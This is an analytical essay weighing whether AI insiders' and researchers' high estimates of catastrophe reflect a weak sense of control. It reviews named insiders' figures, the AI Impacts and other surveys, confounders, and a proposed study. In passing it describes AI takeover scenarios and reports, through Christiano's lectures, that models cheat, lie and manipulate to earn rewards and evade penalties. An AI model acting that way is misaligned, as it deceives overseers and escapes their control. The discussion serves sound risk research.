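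But a sincere belief can also be an excuse. Bandura's methods work best on people who believe them. A leader may honestly feel that he has no choice because that belief lets him keep doing work he loves, and he may still be wrong about his options. So it is more useful to ask whether he looks for evidence that he has more control than he thought. Irving's conditional pause would provide some, because a company that tried it would learn whether its rivals would follow.

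## Does a low sense of control explain insiders' high estimates?

If a leading company paused and its rivals followed, its leaders would learn that they had more control than they thought. Their estimates of the risk of catastrophe should then fall, because a careful industry is probably safer. If feeling powerless had also distorted their judgement, the estimates should fall further than the new facts justify. No such pause has happened yet, so the best available evidence is what insiders have said about the odds and their own power, along with surveys of AI researchers.

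### What would count as a reversal

People who feel less in control usually see more risk. This pattern can hold even for AI insiders, many of whom fear the technology they know best. An engineer who feels unable to change where AI leads and puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% fits it. Her low sense of control is unexpected, since most people would assume that the builders of a technology control it.

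A reversal would pair a strong sense of control with a high estimate, or a weak sense of control with a low one. One person can only be an exception, because the pattern is a comparison between people. If an executive feels powerful and says 30%, while an engineer feels powerless and says 40%, the executive's answer looks like a reversal on its own. Together, the two answers follow the usual pattern, because the person who feels less control gives the higher estimate.

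Samuel Marks's impression is that senior staff are the most concerned, but he didn't say whether they also feel more in control. Unless they do, his impression doesn't suggest that concern rises with a sense of control across a whole workforce.

### Insiders who have given a number and a view on control

At least eight current or former leaders and employees have both estimated the risk and said something that bears on control. Besides Amodei and Hubinger, they include Elon Musk, who has put the chance that AI destroys humanity as high as 20%, Ghaffary reports. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, says there is at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction. He called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Irving compares the odds of extinction to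 a coin toss, according to the Czech technology site SMARTmania. Palisade Research published interviews with both Nanda and Irving.

Marcus Williams works on OpenAI's safety oversight team and has studied how to catch models that deceive people or cheat to earn rewards. In September he wrote on X that human extinction within a few years was very likely unless governments regulated AI or the labs slowed down together. He said 70% within three years when asked for a percentage, according to Aaj Tak's *3 साल में खत्म हो सकती है इंसानी दुनिया?*. El Balad's *إنذار من داخل OpenAI.. الذكاء الاصطناعي يهدد بانقراض البشر خلال 3 سنوات* reports that he called regulation or a coordinated slowdown very possible.

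*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reproduces the lectures Paul Christiano gave in November on the chance of an AI takeover. Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and now sits on its foundation's board, but he was speaking only for himself. He uses "takeover" to mean a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no more stop them than an ordinary citizen could stop the US military. He thinks a takeover would probably kill many people but would not necessarily cause extinction.

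Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI until 2024 and is now at the AI Futures Project. According to the blogger gcoleman86 in *The OpenAI Whistleblower*, Kokotajlo sees a 70% chance that the current path ends in everyone's death or something nearly as bad.

| Insider | Estimate and date | View on control | Little control with a high estimate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 25% that things go "really, really badly" (September 2025) | One company can't set the industry's pace, but builders' choices can make the risk very small (2026) | Yes for company control, no for collective control |
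| Musk | Up to 20% that AI destroys humanity (by September 2026) | "Dario is right" (September 2026) | Impossible to tell |
| Hubinger | Over 10% for extinction within a decade (September 2026) | Nobody has a plan to align superintelligence | Only for control over AI systems |
| Nanda | At least 10% for extinction (2026) | His own work directly reduces the risk | No |
| Irving | About 50% for extinction (2026) | Companies could stop without waiting for rivals | No |
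| Williams | About 70% for extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown (September 2026) | Both are very possible | No |
| Christiano | About 50% for a takeover, if developers build AI as fast and easily as they can (November 2026) | Slowing down would help, but may be costly and hard to sustain | Mixed |
| Kokotajlo | 70% for extinction or something close to it, on the current path (2026) | A deal between the US and China could slow AI, but his plan for one is a wish list | Probably |

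Irving is the clearest exception. SMARTmania reports that he told Reuters Amodei's call for pacing didn't go far enough, because companies exaggerate how much of the race is a coordination problem. He thinks the companies have a lot of control, yet he gives one of the highest estimates in the table. But he was describing the companies' power, not his own. A former employee can believe that a company could stop tomorrow and still feel that nothing he says will make it do so.

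Nanda's exception concerns his own power. Asked why he stays at Google DeepMind, he said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks. This could be a reversal, but job choice can produce the same combination of beliefs. Someone who sees little danger has less reason to work on safety, and someone who sees great danger but no way to reduce it has less reason to stay. People who remain in safety jobs will therefore tend to see both a large risk and a chance to lower it, even if neither belief affects the other.

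Hubinger's view on control is about the AI systems themselves. He also said the risk from present models "is low", according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, so his estimate is mostly about systems that don't exist yet.

Kokotajlo probably comes closest to fitting this explanation. His group has published a plan under which the United States and China would agree by 2029 to make their AI development fully transparent and would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. He calls the plan a wish list rather than a forecast, which suggests he doubts that anyone will use the collective control it describes.

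Several insiders who describe the race most vividly gave no probability of catastrophe with their warnings, so their estimates could be 5% or 50%. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote, as quoted in Business Standard, that the world is "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and that going slower would give people time to make it go well. His colleague Jason Wolfe called the pace "frankly terrifying" and said no company or country could solve the problem in isolation.

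The table also lacks anyone with a clearly low estimate. Mark Zuckerberg's complaints about predictions of doom suggest a low estimate but don't include one. If he also feels in control, he fits the usual pattern. Without more people like him, the table can't show whether less worried insiders feel more powerful. Eight alarmed people who feel different amounts of control can show that a high estimate doesn't require a sense of powerlessness, but not how the two are usually related.

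The estimates are also hard to compare, partly because they cover different periods. If the risk were spread evenly over time, Williams's 70% over three years would be about 33% a year, and Hubinger's 10% over ten years would be about 1% a year. Neither man claims an even spread, and Hubinger's figure is a minimum, but they could disagree by much more than 70% and 10% suggest. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) says that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Someone who uses the number that way may not have made a calculation that a low sense of control could distort.

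### Estimates that assume the race goes on

Some of these estimates are conditional. Williams gave his 70% on the assumption that nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown, so it is an estimate of *h*, the chance of catastrophe on the hasty path in the fork described at the start. Christiano's coin flip is also an estimate of *h*, since he was describing what would happen if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could.

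Feeling unable to stop the race would lower *s*, the chance of the careful path, but *s* doesn't affect an estimate that already assumes haste. Williams's beliefs about whether anyone can stop the race therefore can't explain his 70% estimate, at least not through *s*. He is also fairly hopeful that someone can stop it.

His overall estimate must be lower than 70% if he thinks a slowdown would help. For example, if he gave regulation or a slowdown an even chance and thought it would cut the risk to 10%, his overall estimate would be 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 70% = 40%. In this invented example, repeating his 70% without the condition would overstate his overall estimate by 30 percentage points.

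Anxiety could still affect *h* directly. A frightened person may picture a worse race than a calm one, and research on optimistic bias found that anxious people tend to give higher estimates of their own risk. But fear would cause this effect, and fear of AI can have causes other than feeling powerless over competitors.

The part of an estimate due to the race is *h* minus *c*, where *c* is the chance of catastrophe on the careful path. Christiano doesn't give a figure for *c*. He hopes the real probability of a takeover is much lower than a coin flip because developers won't take the very fastest route, but says the risk remains "exceptionally high" even with realistic policy responses. Racing would account for 40 of his 50 percentage points if *c* were 10%, but only 15 if *c* were 35%.

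He also worries that caution might be hard to sustain. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) quotes him as saying that security at the leading labs is weak, so if a company built a very powerful system and delayed its release for safety reasons, somebody might steal the model or the techniques behind it. Because of this risk, a coordinated slowdown among American companies would still leave some danger from rivals. He therefore wants the companies to pause improvements to their algorithms until security and alignment are ready.

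EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) also reports that he gave a 10% chance of a takeover within one year. The 50% estimate assumes that the labs take no proactive steps, so the two figures may differ partly because of that condition and not just because of the extra time.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and can revise them. In late 2025, 272 AI experts from around the world rated 24 risks. If business continued as usual, they thought 18 of them would have more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. With practical measures to reduce the risks, they thought only five would.

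These experts evidently believe that people acting together have a lot of control. They ranked competitive dynamics among the five risks likely to cause the most severe harm, but the five risks that stayed above 10% after the measures included dangerous AI capabilities and not competitive dynamics. However, the study's examples of a catastrophic outcome were a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which are far less severe than human extinction. The drop also reflects a package of measures, so we can't tell how much of it would come from ending a race.

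### Other reasons for fear and powerlessness to go together

Even if a survey found that the most worried insiders felt the least control, the worry might have come first. Christiano thinks there is a reasonable chance that within a year developers will build AI that is much better than people at almost everything, and that humans "would have very little chance of competing with them or controlling them". He infers this lack of control from how capable he thinks AI could become.

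The order of leaders' public statements slightly supports this view. Amodei gave his 25% estimate in September 2025 and said at Davos the following January that rivals made a slower pace impossible. In 2023, he had opposed a pause on the grounds that nobody would know how to use the time. But he may have worried about rivals for years before saying so publicly.

Alternatively, a single belief may produce both the fear and the sense of powerlessness. Someone who thinks alignment is very hard has reason both to give a high estimate and to doubt that anyone will control advanced AI. Christiano's lectures describe evidence that could lead someone to this belief. He says current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

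A calculation with invented numbers shows how misleading the result could be. Suppose 50 researchers think alignment is hard and put the risk of catastrophe at 30%, while another 50 think it is easy and say 5%. Of those who think it is hard, 40 feel powerless, compared with 10 of those who think it is easy. The 50 researchers who feel powerless then give an average estimate of

(40 × 30% + 10 × 5%) / 50 = 25%

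and the 50 who feel in control give an average of

(10 × 30% + 40 × 5%) / 50 = 10%

A survey could find that researchers who feel powerless give estimates 15 percentage points higher, even if feeling powerless didn't affect any of their answers. Beliefs about how hard alignment is could produce the whole gap, which would then disappear if the survey compared only researchers who agreed about the difficulty. This confounding may be especially strong among the named insiders, because Hubinger, Nanda, Irving, Williams and Christiano have all worked on AI safety and see models misbehave in their work.

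### Numbers that are meant to persuade

Insiders who want governments to act have a reason to emphasise both the danger and their own lack of power. A high estimate makes action seem urgent, and if no company can act alone, the action must come from the government. "70% unless you regulate" is especially effective because the worse the hasty path sounds, the stronger the case for regulation. Williams may sincerely believe his figure, but he gave it in a thread calling for regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

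Companies have other motives too. According to Axios, many people saw Hubinger's post either as a blunder or as fear marketing by Anthropic, weeks before a share offering that could value the company at $2 trillion. The marketing theory has some appeal because warning that a product could end the world implies that it is powerful. But Hubinger also said that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control, which a company would be unlikely to advertise. Axios compared the post to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

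Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told her interviewers that people should be suspicious of what she says about marketing because a lab pays her, SMARTmania reports. By that standard, people who have left the labs deserve more trust. Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign exit papers that would have restricted what he could say about OpenAI, according to gcoleman86, and that is hard to explain as marketing for the company. But former employees aren't necessarily neutral, and Kokotajlo now works for an organisation that exists to warn about and plan for advanced AI.

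The motive to persuade explains what insiders say about control better than it explains their risk estimates. A leader could exaggerate how trapped he feels without inflating his private estimate. Researchers who answer surveys have little to gain from exaggerating, yet many of them also give high estimates.

### What surveys of AI researchers add

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, and published the latest results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, explains why reports give different numbers of respondents. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published in 2023 at six leading conferences and journals. It received 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Of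 these, 1,489 answered one of three versions of the question about extinction.

The general version of the question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes that wording from the 2023 survey, and Portfolio describes the 2024 question in the same terms. In 2024, the average answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

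By this measure, Hubinger's "greater than 10 percent" and Nanda's "at least 10%" are close to ordinary for the field, at least as minimums. Most of the researchers in the survey probably don't work at a leading company, and few can influence its training schedule. They give high estimates anyway, so people can do so without being trapped in a race. A low sense of control could still play a role, because academics may also feel that they have little influence over AI.

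Respondents were also partly estimating the chance of losing control, because "disempowerment" in the question means that humanity permanently loses its power over its own future. If people with a weak sense of control gave higher answers, that might only mean they thought a loss of control was likely.

Nolan reports that in the 2022 survey, the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI at 5%, but at 10% when the question was specifically about humanity losing control of advanced AI systems. The second estimate should be no higher than the first, because a disaster that results from losing control of AI is also a disaster that AI causes. Naming the loss of control may have made the disaster easier to imagine. This hints that thinking about control can raise an estimate without any new information. But the question concerned control over AI systems,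 and Nolan mentions no version about competition.

Changes over time are harder to interpret than they look. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The 1,321 who answered the general question gave a median of 5%. The median doubled to 10% within about a year, but the average rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, and 51% of respondents in 2024 answered 10% or above, so the median would have been lower if a few in every hundred had answered 5% instead.

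Median estimates of catastrophe don't closely track expectations about the speed of progress either. In 2022, researchers gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2059. In 2023, that date moved up to 2047, but the median estimate of catastrophe stayed at 5%. In the following survey, the date moved only to 2042, but the median doubled to 10%.

The survey also asked which global pace of AI development would make respondents most optimistic about the next five years. About 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. If the same people answered both questions, at least 17% of them put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% or more and still didn't prefer a slower pace. Since the question was about the global pace, fear of falling behind a rival wouldn't explain their answers. They may think the danger is the same at any speed,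 or that faster progress will bring solutions sooner.

None of the results Portfolio describes measure how much control respondents felt they had. The survey reached some company staff, but its researchers think people at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less than they used to. The answers also predate the break-ins of July 2026. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that critics underrate the method because of misunderstandings, but even a sound method can't correct for employees who were never invited.

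For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that progress would become explosive. Any gap between the two groups' catastrophe estimates could therefore come from different beliefs about how fast AI will progress, even if both groups felt equally powerless.

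In a smaller survey, reported in November 2026, the technology publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October. All had written or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping development, apparently in the same survey.

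These answers aren't catastrophe estimates, because "very plausible" has no fixed probability and a major risk to humanity could be much less severe than extinction. Even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points on the 30.4%, and it is unclear how many researchers Cybernews invited or how many of the 103 worked at leading companies. The survey doesn't seem to have measured perceived control either. Most respondents thought the main dangers came from how people might use AI and how its spread might affect society, which suggests that control over AI systems wasn't their chief concern.

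The wording of a question can matter as much as who answers it. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organisers asked the audience a version of AI Impacts' question with the word "unimpeded" added in brackets. The average answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% in the 2023 survey. The organisers list the added word as a probable reason for the difference, along with the audience having chosen to attend and more than two years of rapid progress in AI. An estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI is closer to *h*, so a survey of insiders should make clear whether it assumes that the race continues.

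### A study that could separate the explanations

The anonymous survey of company staff suggested earlier would be more useful if it also asked about company control, about *s*, *c* and *h* separately, and about how hard people think alignment is. A large gap between *h* and *c* would suggest that staff think haste itself is dangerous, while a small gap would suggest that they blame the technology. If feeling powerless distorts judgement, staff who feel that way should give higher estimates of *h* and *c* than colleagues who feel more in control but agree with them about alignment.

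A weaker relationship takes a larger sample to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.28, the figure among gay men at high risk in the HIV studies, a researcher would need about 100 people. For a correlation of −0.10, the researcher would need about 780, a large share of some companies' research staff.

Unlike a survey, an experiment could rule out every common cause. Researchers could ask a random half of the participants to describe a time when they changed a decision at work, and the other half to describe a time when they tried and failed. Neither task would give participants new information about AI or rival companies, so the two groups should on average give the same answers for *h*. If the group that described failing gave higher figures, their sense of control would be affecting their estimates.
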